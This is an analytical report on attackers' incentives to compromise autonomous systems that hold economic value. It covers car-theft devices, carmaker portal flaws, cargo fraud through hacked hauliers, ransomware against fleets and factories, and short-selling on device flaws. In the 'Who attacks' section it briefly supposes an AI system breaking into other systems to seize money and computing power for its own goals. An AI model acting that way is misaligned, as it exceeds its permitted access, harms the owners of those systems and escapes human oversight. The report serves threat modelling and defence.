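# Attacker incentives to compromise autonomous systems that control economic assets

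## How an attacker weighs an attack

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Many now control economic assets, meaning anything of value, such as a vehicle, its cargo, a production line or the balance of an account. An attacker who compromises the system, by gaining unauthorized control over it or influence on its actions, also gains some control over the asset. The attacker's incentive depends on what the attack would bring in, what it would take to carry out and what happens to attackers who get caught. Security engineers need to estimate these factors for a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack a system, why, how and with what result.

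Four examples recur below. A robotaxi fleet is a set of driverless cars that carry paying passengers and are directed by one company's control service. A delivery or factory robot moves parcels along a pavement or parts along a production line. A connected car only partly fits the definition because it has a human driver, but its software accepts commands over a mobile network and can unlock the doors or report the car's position without the driver's consent. An AI agent with a payment account is a program built on an AI model that takes actions over many steps using tools, including one that spends money. A thief can load a delivery robot into a van but can't do the same with an AI agent, though the agent's money can be moved abroad in seconds.

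In late 2026, autonomous systems that control economic assets are common in factories, increasingly common on roads and still rare in shopping. The world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, though many of them repeat a fixed routine with little autonomy (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, including 117,500 for transport and logistics (International Federation of Robotics, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, leads its industry with roughly 4,000 vehicles in more than a dozen metropolitan areas (Gil, *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, 2026) and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, *Waymo plans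 to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Its cars completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). AI agents still account for a small share of commerce. The analytics firm Chainalysis has found more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a single blockchain (Grigera Naón, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, 2026), but Visa processes 281 billion transactions a year, and its head still calls agent commerce "very small" (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026). The same article reports research, cited by Mastercard in July, that attributes 0.4% of the world's online purchases and 0.2% of their value to agents, which implies that an agent's average purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase.

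### Who attacks

Thieves want the asset, or some part of it they can sell. Extortion gangs stop a machine, or threaten to, and demand money from its owner, so they don't need to find a buyer for it. States want to gather intelligence, gain leverage or damage a rival, and they pay their hackers a salary, so an operation that loses money can still count as a success. Protesters want to draw attention to a cause or get rid of the machines, while pranksters want a laugh or a video.

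Insiders are employees and contractors, who may have any of these motives. They may already have the passwords, so the attack takes little money or effort, but they are also among a small number of likely suspects. The last kind of attacker is an AI system that breaks into other systems for its own goals, without a person directing it. Money and computing power are useful for many goals, so such a system could have reason to take them whatever its final goal was.

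*Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues, 2019), a study of legal liability from the research organisation RAND, shows how widely these motives can differ even when the target is always a vehicle or the road system around it. It builds four scenarios from real hacks of, and damage involving, conventional vehicles. In one, a lone hacker disables a self-driving car and demands a ransom from its owner. In another, a hacker steers a military officer's car into a jet parked by a hangar. In a third, hackers manipulate traffic lights to cause crashes. In the fourth, malware planted in a rental company's car spreads to the company's other systems and exposes customers' credit card details, which the criminals use for fraud. The scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often such attacks happen, and the researchers thought the probability could be low. Only two of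 the four bring the attacker any money, and in the rental case it comes from the stolen card details, with the car serving only as access to the company's systems.

### The calculation

The same sum can describe all of these attackers, provided its terms are broad enough:

**net gain = pG − C − qF**

G is the extractable value, meaning what the attacker can turn to their own use. C is the cost of the attack: tools, travel, helpers, and perhaps an exploit (a working method of using a flaw to compromise a system). F is the penalty, expressed in money, and q is the chance of getting caught and having to pay it.

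The remaining term, p, is the chance that the attacker both breaks into the system and cashes out, which means turning control of it into money they can spend. Suppose four in ten attempts to break into a payment account succeed, and half of the stolen balances reach an account the thief can draw on before a bank freezes them. Then p is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

An attack is attractive only if its net gain is positive and exceeds what the attacker could gain from the next best use of the same time, whether an honest job or an easier crime. C therefore excludes the value of the attacker's own hours, which would otherwise be counted twice. The second condition matters a good deal for robots and vehicles, because criminals who could profit from hacking one may make more from ordinary email fraud.

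This way of thinking about crime comes from the American economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people offend when the utility they expect from it, meaning the satisfaction weighted by the odds, exceeds what they could get by putting their time and resources to other uses. On this view criminals need not have different basic motives from anyone else. They face different costs and benefits. Becker's expression for the expected utility of an offence, with q and F in place of the original symbols, is

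EU = q·U(Y − F) + (1 − q)·U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence and U converts income into satisfaction. The offender keeps Y minus the penalty F with probability q, and all of Y otherwise. If satisfaction rises in proportion to income, the expression reduces to Y − qF. Replacing Y with pG − C, the expected takings minus the cost of the attack, gives the net-gain formula.

Becker defined Y as "monetary plus psychic" income, so the formula also covers protesters, pranksters and states. For a protester, G is the value they place on the publicity, and they don't need to cash anything out. Outsiders can't observe this kind of G, so an analyst can explain any attack after the fact by choosing a suitable value. The formula is therefore much more informative about attackers who want money.

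F also varies with the person. Becker measured the cost of a prison sentence by the prisoner's forgone earnings and the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence usually costs more for someone who could earn more outside. A well-paid engineer who sabotages an employer's robots has more to lose than an unemployed teenager. A state's hackers working from their own capital have very little to fear from a foreign court, because q is close to zero.

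### Three different values

An attacker's gain can differ from both the asset's value and the victim's loss, so an expensive machine is not necessarily one that someone wants to steal.

An asset's value is roughly what it would cost to replace. The victim's loss can be much smaller, if the police find a stolen robot an hour later, or much larger. Waymo's cars complete about 51,000 rides a day in California. At an illustrative fare of $20, an attacker who halted them all for a day would cost Waymo about $1 million in revenue without damaging any cars. The loss can also spread beyond the owner. Winkelman and colleagues found that vehicle makers, software suppliers and distributors might all face civil liability for a criminal's hack, and that some large attacks might not be insurable.

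The attacker does not automatically receive any of this money. A prankster who halts the fleet gets none of the $1 million. An extortion gang might get part of it if the company would rather pay than wait. For a saboteur, however, the victim's loss is the goal, so G rises with the damage.

Becker kept the harm from crime separate from the offenders' gain, and called the difference the net damage to society. For theft and fraud, though, he treated the two as equal to a first approximation, with criminals gaining what their victims lose. That approximation is reasonable for cash but poor for a robot with a tracking device, a serial number and few second-hand buyers. A threat model that uses the purchase price of such a robot to estimate the attacker's reward will exaggerate the danger of theft. It may also miss the danger of extortion, where the reward depends on the cost of downtime and has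 little to do with the price of the machine.

### A robot and an account

A criminal might choose between a $50,000 delivery robot, whose parts would fetch $3,000, and an AI agent's payment account with $5,000 in it. These figures are illustrative.

| | Robot | Payment account |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the asset | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Extractable value (G) | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of success, including cash-out (p) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
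| Expected takings (pG) | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the attack (C) | $800 | $50 |
| Expected penalty (qF) | $500 | $50 |
| **Net gain** | **$200** | **$900** |

The account is a better target than the robot by $700, even though it holds only a tenth of what the robot is worth and four in five attempts on it fail.

Part of the reason is that the thief can't capture most of the robot's value. Buyers of whole delivery robots are hard to find, so the thief has to dismantle the robot and loses 94% of its value, whereas money in an account needs neither dismantling nor a buyer. If the thief could sell the whole robot at full price, the expected takings would be $25,000 and the net gain $23,700, and the thief would have no reason to consider the account.

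The rest of the reason is cost. Even after that shrinkage, the robot brings in more on average than the account, $1,500 against $1,000. But the thief has to spend $800 on a van, tools and a helper, and has to stand in a street next to a machine covered in cameras. An attempt on the account costs $50 and can be made from another continent. The robot theft has to succeed at least 43% of the time to break even, while the attack on the account has to succeed only 2% of the time, so a criminal can fail at it repeatedly and still profit.

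The robot looks like an even worse target on the second test. If stealing and stripping it takes two days, the thief earns $100 a day, less than many legal jobs pay.

The calculations also suggest where defenders could usefully spend money. A more expensive robot is no more attractive to an attacker if its parts still sell for $3,000, and parts that work only in their original robot would push G towards zero. A $500 spending limit on the account would cut the expected takings to $100, which equals the cost plus the expected penalty, leaving no net gain. These calculations cover one attack on one target, and they change when a single exploit works on every member of a fleet.

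### Where the formula is too simple

Multiplying q by F makes a 5% chance of a $10,000 penalty equal to a 50% chance of a $1,000 penalty, since both come to the $500 in the robot example. People may not weigh a rare, severe punishment the same as a frequent, mild one, though. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to an increase in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, while offenders who dislike risk respond more to the punishment. He cited estimates from American states for seven serious crimes, including burglary and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually had the stronger effect. This would make detection a better deterrent than long sentences. It is uncertain whether what held for car thieves in the 1960s also holds for people who drain accounts from abroad, but a larger penalty adds little to the expected cost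 of a crime when arrest is unlikely. If the chance of arrest is one in a thousand, a $50,000 penalty adds only $50, and doubling it adds only another $50.

A more common objection is that criminals do not make careful calculations. Becker anticipated this, and wrote that his approach does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation" or the other caricatures of economic theory. It assumes only that people generally respond to costs and rewards as they see them. An attacker's decision therefore depends on the costs and rewards they expect. A thief who wrongly believes a robot's battery will sell for $10,000 will still take the robot, leaving its owner $50,000 poorer.

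## Stealing vehicles and freight

The simplest way to profit from a machine is to steal it or its cargo and sell what was stolen. The thief first needs access, which may mean starting a car without its key or collecting a load under a false name. The thief then has to take the goods somewhere to unload or dismantle them before anyone notices, and find a buyer.

Thieves lose part of a load's value at every stage. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a gang targets truckloads worth $300,000 each. It seizes the load in 60% of attempts, and in 80% of those cases it reaches a warehouse before the owner or the police catch up. A buyer then pays 30% of the normal price, or $90,000. The expected takings per attempt are 0.6 × 0.8 × $90,000, or $43,200, about 14% of the load's value. The resale discount reduces the takings more than failed attempts do. If the gang seized every load and got it to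 a warehouse, the expected takings would rise to $90,000, but if buyers paid full price instead, they would rise to $144,000.

Buyers of stolen goods expect a discount because the police may seize the goods, there is no invoice or warranty, and the seller is in a hurry. The discount is probably smallest for goods that are hard to identify. Bottled juice has no serial numbers and people drink it within weeks, and copper is untraceable once a scrap dealer has melted it. Servers are easier to trace, but a pallet of them is worth far more than a pallet of juice.

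Thieves steal many kinds of freight. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) breaks down the 547 cargo crime incidents that CargoNet, a service of the data company Verisk, recorded in the United States and Canada from July to September 2026. Food and drink accounted for 94 incidents and metals for 63, more than half of them copper. Electronics accounted for only 46, but many of the quarter's 19 thefts worth $1 million or more involved high-value electronics and data centre materials.

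### Stealing a car electronically

Cars are unusually convenient to steal because thieves can drive them away, and there are plenty of buyers for used cars and parts. The hard part is gaining access. Many modern cars start when they detect the owner's key nearby through a coded radio exchange. In a relay attack, thieves extend the range of that exchange without having to break the code, so that a key in a hallway seems to be next to the car outside.

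Owners learned to keep their keys in metal boxes, which block the signal, and some carmakers began to supply keys that go into sleep mode after lying still for a few minutes. Ken Tindell, the chief technology officer of Canis Automotive Labs, wrote in a blog post that thieves did not want to give up "a lucrative activity", so they found a way to bypass the key system entirely (quoted in Unangst, 2023, *CAN Injection*).

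*The CAN Injection attack* (Tindell, 2023) describes the theft of a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a car security researcher. A few weeks before the theft, Tabor had found damage to the front of the car that looked like vandalism but was a failed first attempt to steal it. The fault codes that the car had sent to Toyota's online service led him to suspect that someone had tampered with its internal network, so he bought a theft device from a dark-web seller for himself and Tindell to take apart. The electronics were hidden in the case of a portable speaker. Once a thief connects the device to the car's wiring, it sends forged messages that unlock the doors and switch off the immobiliser, which normally stops the engine from starting without the key.

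The forgery works because Toyota used sophisticated cryptography to protect the radio link between key and car, but not the messages that passed from the key receiver to the engine and doors. Tindell argues that cryptographic protection for those internal messages would defeat the attack. He says carmakers could add it to existing cars through a software update, although they would have to create, distribute and store the secret keys securely.

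The news site SecurityWeek reported that sellers advertised devices of this kind for up to €5,000 (about $5,500), often as "emergency start" tools for locksmiths and owners who had lost their keys. The parts cost about $10, according to The Drive's *Shadetree hackers are stealing cars by injecting code into headlight wiring*. A thief who buys one is therefore paying almost entirely for somebody else's expertise, and doesn't need to understand the car's network. The sellers' lists covered models from more than a dozen makes, including BMW, Ford, Honda and Jeep.

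The price also gives a rough idea of what thieves expect to earn. A thief who earns $2,000 per car after paying helpers would recover $5,500 with the third car, while one who earns $500 would need eleven. Either could be a good investment for a gang that steals cars every week. But $5,500 is the top asking price, and it doesn't prove that many people paid that much. Thieves used the method on Tabor's car and came back after failing the first time, which is better evidence that it makes money.

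### Unlocking cars through the maker's website

A thief with a wiring device still has to find a suitable car and stand beside it. Flaws in two carmakers' online services could have made the search much easier. In June 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found that they could control Kia cars knowing only the licence plate. Curry reports in *Hacking Kia* that the process took about 30 seconds and worked whether or not the owner subscribed to Kia's online service. On nearly all the models from 2022 onwards that he lists, an attacker could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop the engine, and operate the horn and lights. On some, the attacker could also use the cameras. The flaws also exposed the owner's name, phone number, email and home address, and let the attacker become a second user of the car without the owner's knowledge.

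*Hacking Subaru* describes how Curry and Shubham Shah used a weakness in a Subaru website for employees to take over an employee's account in November 2024. The account gave them access to Subaru's connected cars and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could unlock and start a car, and retrieve a year of its location history, accurate to within five metres. The history for the 2023 Impreza Curry had bought his mother contained about 1,600 locations. They also unlocked a friend's car remotely, with her permission, and she received no message or email alerting her.

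No theft is known to have followed in either case. Curry writes that Kia confirmed nobody had exploited its flaws maliciously. He says nobody maliciously exploited Subaru's either, and that the company fixed them within a day of his report. He published the Subaru findings two months after the fix and never released the tool he had built for Kia, so thieves could not have copied either method from him. However, these assurances depend on recognising misuse in the records, which may be hard. Curry points out that Subaru employees routinely look up strangers' cars and billing details, so a thief using an employee's account might not have stood out.

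Even an undetected thief could not have stolen a car through the portals alone. Neither list of commands includes driving, and starting an engine remotely does not normally allow someone to drive off without the key. The portals were more useful for stealing belongings from a car, stalking its owner or planning a theft by other means. A thief who saw an expensive Kia in traffic could have found out where it was parked overnight, unlocked it remotely and arrived with a wiring device. That would raise the chance of success and reduce the time spent at the scene, but the thief would still have to go there in person and find a buyer afterwards.

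### Stealing freight by hacking the paperwork

Freight thieves have found a way to get the haulage industry to do much of the physical work for them. Shippers often hire a broker, a company that finds a haulier to carry each load, and brokers advertise loads on online marketplaces called load boards. Because the parties may never meet, a criminal who controls a haulier's email and accounts can pass for the haulier.

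*Remote access, real cargo*, published by the security company Proofpoint in November 2025, describes how gangs stole freight by hacking hauliers. The gangs broke into load-board accounts, advertised loads that did not exist and sent malicious links to the hauliers that replied. The links installed remote-access software, often the kind of commercial tool that IT departments use. Once a gang controlled a haulier's computers, it could bid for genuine loads in the haulier's name. In one account that Proofpoint found on Reddit, the intruders deleted a haulier's existing bookings, blocked notifications to its dispatcher and added their own device to the dispatcher's phone line, then booked loads as the company. Proofpoint had high confidence that the hackers were working with organised crime groups, and thought that the stolen goods were most likely sold online or shipped overseas.

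Other schemes redirect loads that are already on the road. Verisk (2026) warns that a criminal who changes the delivery address after pickup can get past checks that cover only the choice of haulier. A genuine haulier with an honest driver can then deliver the goods to the thief. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes criminals using hacked accounts and false identities to steal shipments and reroute deliveries, and dates the intrusions into brokers' and hauliers' systems to at least 2024.

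These gangs work hard to keep their access. In February 2026 researchers from Proofpoint ran one gang's malicious software inside a decoy network, which stayed compromised for more than a month. The intruders installed several remote-access tools so that losing one would not lock them out, and used a service that digitally signs malicious software to help it avoid detection. The Record's *Cargo thieving hackers running sophisticated campaigns* notes that the same criminals also siphon off payments, so they can weigh stealing a load against stealing the money moving through the haulier's accounts.

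The sums at stake are large, although estimates vary enormously. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) counts 3,594 incidents in the United States and Canada that year, about the same as in 2024, but with losses up 60%. The average theft was worth $273,990. Claims Journal reports that in the first nine months of 2026, incidents fell by a quarter from the same period of 2025, to 2,072, while losses rose 39% to $718.9 million and the average value reached $448,456.

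| Estimate of cargo theft losses | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CargoNet, United States and Canada | 2025 | $725 million |
| CargoNet, United States and Canada | January to September 2026 | $718.9 million |
| Geotab, North America | 2025 | $6.6 billion |
| National Insurance Crime Bureau | Annual figure that Proofpoint cited in 2025 | $34 billion |

The largest figure is 47 times CargoNet's total for 2025. CargoNet's total covers only incidents it has recorded, so it is best read as a minimum, and the other figures must include much that CargoNet does not record. CargoNet's own figures for the first half of 2026 also differ. Its July 4 holiday analysis put losses at more than $359 million, but its estimates for the two quarters add up to $436 million.

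None of these figures measures what thieves earn. If buyers paid 30% of the normal price, as in the earlier example, thieves would have earned about $218 million from the $725 million of goods stolen in 2025. Hacking also accounts for only part of the total. Fictitious pickups, in which criminals obtain a load by deception, made up roughly a quarter of incidents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18%, and some of those require only a convincing phone call or forged papers.

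Hacking seems to be persisting while older methods of theft decline. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) reports that thefts of loaded trucks and trailers fell significantly in the second quarter, while email fraud and the misdirection of shipments continued at a steady level. Keith Lewis, who runs operations at CargoNet, told The Trucker (2026) that organised theft now follows "value, demand and resale opportunity". Access to a broker's or haulier's system can help gangs choose targets on that basis, because it can show them what a trailer contains before they approach it.

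Everyday goods can be attractive targets for cargo thieves. In June 2026, a shipment of condoms and lubricants valued at $1.7 million disappeared on its way to Walmart (Shchedrina, 2026, *$1.7M condom heist exposes growing cyber-enabled cargo theft risks*). Such goods are small, keep for years and are familiar to shoppers, which should make them fairly easy to sell in batches.

Stealing freight carries a higher expected penalty than purely online fraud, because the goods must arrive at a real address where someone unloads them. In June 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney announced an indictment alleging that a ring stole nearly $5 million of goods by posing as legitimate hauliers. Verisk (2026) says its analysts helped investigators connect the thefts and recover goods. A gang that steals many loads by the same method leaves a pattern, so its chance of getting caught may rise with each theft.

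### When nobody is driving

Removing the driver from a truck removes some opportunities for theft and creates others. Thieves can no longer threaten or bribe the driver, or wait for them to fall asleep at a truck stop, the second most common type of location for cargo theft after warehouses and distribution centres. But if thieves change the delivery address, no driver is there to notice that the new one looks suspicious and call the office to check. Robbing an unoccupied vehicle may also carry a lighter sentence than robbing a person.

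How much drivers protect freight now is debatable, since honest drivers deliver loads to thieves when the paperwork lists the thieves' address. A driverless truck could be safer if its control service accepted only approved depots as destinations. A thief could not then redirect the truck just by changing the address, and would also have to compromise the list of depots or else stop the truck by force. But if the service accepted any address from a customer's account, a stolen password might be enough to send the truck to the thief.

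Diversion could matter even more for a delivery robot, because it would remove the most expensive part of stealing one. In the earlier example, stealing the robot had costs of $800, including a van, and an expected penalty of $500, which left a net gain of $200. Suppose a command could send the robot to the thief's garage, reducing the costs to $300 and the expected penalty to $250. With the same one-in-two chance of success, the net gain would be $950, slightly more than the $900 from the payment account. That figure excludes the cost of obtaining a way to send the command, and if that cost exceeded $750 per stolen robot, the thief would do better with the van.

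The evidence that thieves divert goods by changing an address comes from conventional haulage. CargoNet's quarterly breakdown by commodity, state and type of location does not separate driverless trucks or delivery robots from other vehicles, so it does not show whether anyone has diverted one this way. A stolen autonomous vehicle may report its position and film its surroundings, and its owner may be able to switch it off remotely. Freight thieves can avoid most of these risks by unloading quickly and abandoning the truck, which makes the cargo a more attractive target than the vehicle.

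## Ransom and other profits from stopping machines

An extortion gang can profit from a robotaxi without finding a buyer for it. The gang can stop the car, or the computers the car depends on, and demand payment from the owner to restore service. The usual tool is ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files or locks its systems until the victim pays for a digital key.

### The most an owner would pay

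Suppose a gang disables a robotaxi fleet, and the company loses $400,000 for each day its cars are off the road. Its engineers could rebuild the systems without the gang's help in seven days, at a loss of $2.8 million. A working key from the gang would shorten the stoppage to two days and cut the loss to $800,000. The company estimates a 70% chance that the key works. If it fails, the engineers still need the full seven days.

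Paying then has an expected cost of the ransom plus $1.4 million (0.7 × $800,000 + 0.3 × $2.8 million). Refusing costs $2.8 million. A company that cares only about money should pay if the ransom is less than the difference, which is also $1.4 million. A shorter formula gives the same answer:

**maximum ransom = chance that payment restores service × days saved × daily loss**

With five days saved, that is 0.7 × 5 × $400,000, or $1.4 million.

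The gang will probably get less than this. It has to guess the company's figures, and a locked fleet is worth nothing to it, so even a small payment is better than none. The formula also uses the same loss for every day. A factory with a week's stock in its warehouse may lose little at first, while a robotaxi company could lose more on the tenth day than on the first because its passengers have got used to a rival.

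### What lowers the maximum

Backups reduce the number of days the key saves. If the robotaxi company could restore its own systems in three days, the key would save only one day and the maximum would fall to $280,000. The consultancy S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, and 69% of the ransomware victims it helped had backups that mostly worked, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

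Victims may also doubt that the gang can or will keep its word. S-RM dealt with one gang, BlackCard, that accidentally wiped servers while copying data from them, and another, VanHelsing, that collapsed when a developer ran off with the money and the keys. If such cases reduce the robotaxi company's confidence in the gang from 70% to 40%, the most it should pay drops to $800,000.

This doubt hurts gangs that threaten to publish stolen data more. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), which draws on casework from its subsidiary Coveware, an extortion-response firm, points out that a victim can test a key immediately but cannot check that a gang has deleted its copies of stolen files. When police raided the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data that it had promised to delete for victims who paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly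 advised* (2026) describes a similar case from June 2026, in which someone reportedly paid a gang to delete data stolen from the software company Klue, and a second gang then turned up with samples of it.

An owner who pays a ransom to unlock a stopped fleet can see whether the cars start. But a company that carries passengers would also need to know that the intruders had left nothing behind in the software. If checking every car took as long as rebuilding the systems from scratch, the intruders' key would save no time and the company should pay nothing. A ransom estimate based on a robotaxi company's daily revenue could therefore be much too high.

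Payment bans penalise victims who pay. An expected fine of $1 million would reduce the most that the victim in the example would pay from $1.4 million to $400,000. North Carolina and Florida forbid state and local government bodies from paying, and in July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Supporters hope that gangs will stop attacking organisations that cannot pay. But gangs may first attack some of them to test whether the ban holds, and those victims will bear the full cost of the stoppage. Most private companies can still pay legally unless the gang is under sanctions, although Australia now makes businesses report ransom payments.

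### Stopping the office and stopping the machine

In 2025 an attack crippled Jaguar Land Rover's office IT systems and halted its production worldwide for nearly 40 days, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. Chainalysis's annual ransomware report, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, puts the economic damage at an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), which would make the attack the costliest cyberattack in British history.

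The estimated damage from the Jaguar Land Rover attack comes to more than $60 million a day, but a gang could not have demanded a ransom on that scale. The estimate includes damage to the wider economy, such as suppliers' lost orders, and the company had no reason to pay for other people's losses. It is not publicly known to have paid any ransom. Ransomware gangs collected about $820 million from all their traceable victims that year, a third of the estimated damage from this one attack.

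A gang can stop a car factory without compromising its robots by taking down the systems that order parts and schedule production. The robots can do little without these office systems, which criminals are used to attacking.

Industry statistics tend to group ransomware attacks that stop machines with attacks on ordinary business systems. Upstream's *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026) counts 494 publicly reported incidents across the industry in 2025, of which 44%, or about 217, were related to ransomware. The ransomware figure includes attacks on the business systems of carmakers and suppliers.

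VicOne's *Q1 2026 Situational Awareness Report* (2026) recorded 405 incidents from January to March 2026. Of these, 210 involved office IT, 129 involved systems inside vehicles and only 20 involved operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. The 129 include flaws that researchers found and published, so not all of them were attacks. VicOne also counted 180 ransomware incidents in those three months, nearly as many as Upstream counted in all of 2025. Ransomware may have grown, but the two companies probably also count differently.

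Upstream sells software that detects attacks on connected vehicles, and VicOne is an automotive security company owned by Trend Micro. Both benefit when carmakers worry about hackers. That is a reason to treat their broad categories with caution, but it doesn't make the underlying incidents false.

Upstream describes one case in which criminals held the vehicles themselves to ransom. It says that in mid-2025 attackers got into a remote command system through the phone app that owners use to control their cars. They took over the ignition and door locks, shut the owners out and demanded money to restore access. In its announcement, Upstream doesn't name the carmaker or say how many cars were affected, how much the attackers asked for or whether anybody paid. WardsAuto repeats the story from Upstream's report, so its account isn't independent confirmation.

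The ransom formula suggests that ransoming cars one at a time would be a poor business. An owner who could hire a replacement for $50 a day, and expected a dealer to unlock the car in four days, should pay at most $140 for a key with a 70% chance of working. To make much money, a gang would need to lock many cars, find owners who panic, or use a single flaw to threaten the carmaker with the loss of its whole fleet.

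Attackers can also stop vehicles by disabling a service they depend on. VicOne reports an attack on a provider of in-car breathalysers, which prevent a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The attack disrupted the provider's servers, so drivers couldn't start their cars. A robotaxi fleet has a similar weakness if its cars need a central control service. Its operator would probably be a better target for ransom than individual drivers because the operator loses income from every stopped car.

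It isn't always clear that attackers who stop machines want money. CNA's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026) reported in November that a suspected attack on freezer systems had spoiled food in at least eight countries. *Fresh Cyberattack Hits Supermarket Freezers Across Europe, Stores Forced To Dump Food* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that no group had claimed responsibility. It may therefore have been sabotage with no demand for money.

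### Ransomware for industrial robots

Researchers have shown that ransomware can lock a factory robot directly. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) introduced Akerbeltz, which its creators at the Spanish company Alias Robotics called the first ransomware for industrial robots. They demonstrated it on an arm made by Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robots that work beside people. The attacker breaks into the factory's network, moves through it to reach the robot, and then takes control.

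The researchers wanted to embarrass manufacturers into fixing known flaws. They did not release the source code or explain the method in detail, because they feared that criminals would use them. Like Upstream and VicOne, Alias Robotics sells security products, but a working demonstration is better evidence that the attack is possible than a count of incidents.

There is no well-documented case of criminals using Akerbeltz or a close copy of it. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reprints the account six years later and still presents Akerbeltz as the first of its kind. Secrecy may have helped prevent copies, but a capable gang could have developed its own version in that time, so the lack of copies probably has more to do with money. Robot software varies between manufacturers, and a factory may be able to reload a robot's program from a backup or replace its controller. Ransomware for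 ordinary office computers works against thousands of companies, and the Jaguar Land Rover attack showed that it can also stop a production line.

### Whether ransom still pays

Ransomware gangs are attacking more victims and earning less from each. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites Chainalysis figures showing that payments fell from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million in 2025, while the number of victims the gangs claimed rose by 50%. Payments per claimed victim therefore fell by about 39%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it traces more payments, which would make the fall about a third.

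The victim count comes from websites where gangs name companies to pressure them. Chainalysis quotes the security firm Arete, which saw several gangs repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' sites. Takings per genuine victim may therefore have fallen by less than calculated here.

Estimates of how many victims pay range from 15% to 48%, depending largely on who is counted.

| Victims | Period | Share that paid |
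|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis's worldwide estimate | 2025 | 28% |
| S-RM's clients | 2025 | 24% |
| S-RM's clients in industry and manufacturing | 2025 | 37% |
| Coveware's clients | April to June 2026 | 19% |
| Coveware's clients, data theft only | April to June 2026 | 15% |
| GuidePoint's clients | July to September 2026 | Just under 21% |
| Victims with encrypted data, in Sophos's survey | 2026 report | 48% |

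The highest payment rate, from Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), covers only victims whose data the attackers had encrypted. Sophos found little change from the average of the previous four years. S-RM's overall rate rose from 14% in 2024, and its highest rate was in industry and manufacturing because of the cost of interrupted business. Coveware's rate fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to a record low of 19% two years later, but by then many of the gangs it dealt with were stealing data without encrypting anything.

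Attackers can earn more per victim even when a smaller share of victims pay. In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of Coveware's clients paid, the lowest rate on record, and their average payment was $1.88 million. Multiplying the two gives about $357,000 per case, compared with $157,000 in the previous quarter, when 23% paid. The increase came mainly from one group that extracted very large sums by threatening to publish law firms' files. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the average payment fell by 45% in the third quarter, to $1.03 million, while the payment rate rose slightly.

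Negotiation cases at the security company GuidePoint show a clearer decline. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of clients paying fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. The expected payment per case therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. But GuidePoint had only 29 cases in the latest quarter, and about six ended in payment, so one more large ransom could have changed the result considerably.

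Ransomware gangs remain active even though their takings have fallen. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. This may be partly because attacks have become cheaper. The Record cites figures from the security company Darkweb IQ showing that the average price of access to a company's network, which specialist hackers sell to ransomware gangs, fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. A gang that earns $66,000 per negotiation can afford to buy access to many networks that never yield a ransom.

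The decline in payments may also encourage gangs to go back to shutting down victims' operations. Encryption, disruption and similar damage appeared in 42% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, down from 58% in the first. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler attacks with more predictable results, because so few victims pay for a promise to delete data. That shift would make companies that depend on machines more attractive targets, although the gangs would probably still start with the office computers they know how to attack.

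### Betting on a fall in the share price

An attacker can also profit from a stoppage without asking the victim for anything. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Someone who knows bad news is coming, or can cause it, has an advantage over other traders.

In the best-known example, the investment firm Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude Medical, an American maker of pacemakers and defibrillators, and in August 2016 published a report claiming that hackers could interfere with its devices. The security start-up MedSec had found the flaws and taken them to Muddy Waters before telling the manufacturer, in return for a share of any profits. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% the day the report came out, although nobody is known to have used the flaws against a patient.

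St. Jude denied the claims and sued, and researchers at the University of Michigan disputed part of the evidence. But in January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that flaws in the company's home transmitter could let an intruder drain an implant's battery or trigger inappropriate shocks, and St. Jude released a fix. MedSec had found a way to profit from real flaws without theft or ransom. Its costs were mostly for research, and it faced a lawsuit rather than the prison sentence an extortionist would have faced.

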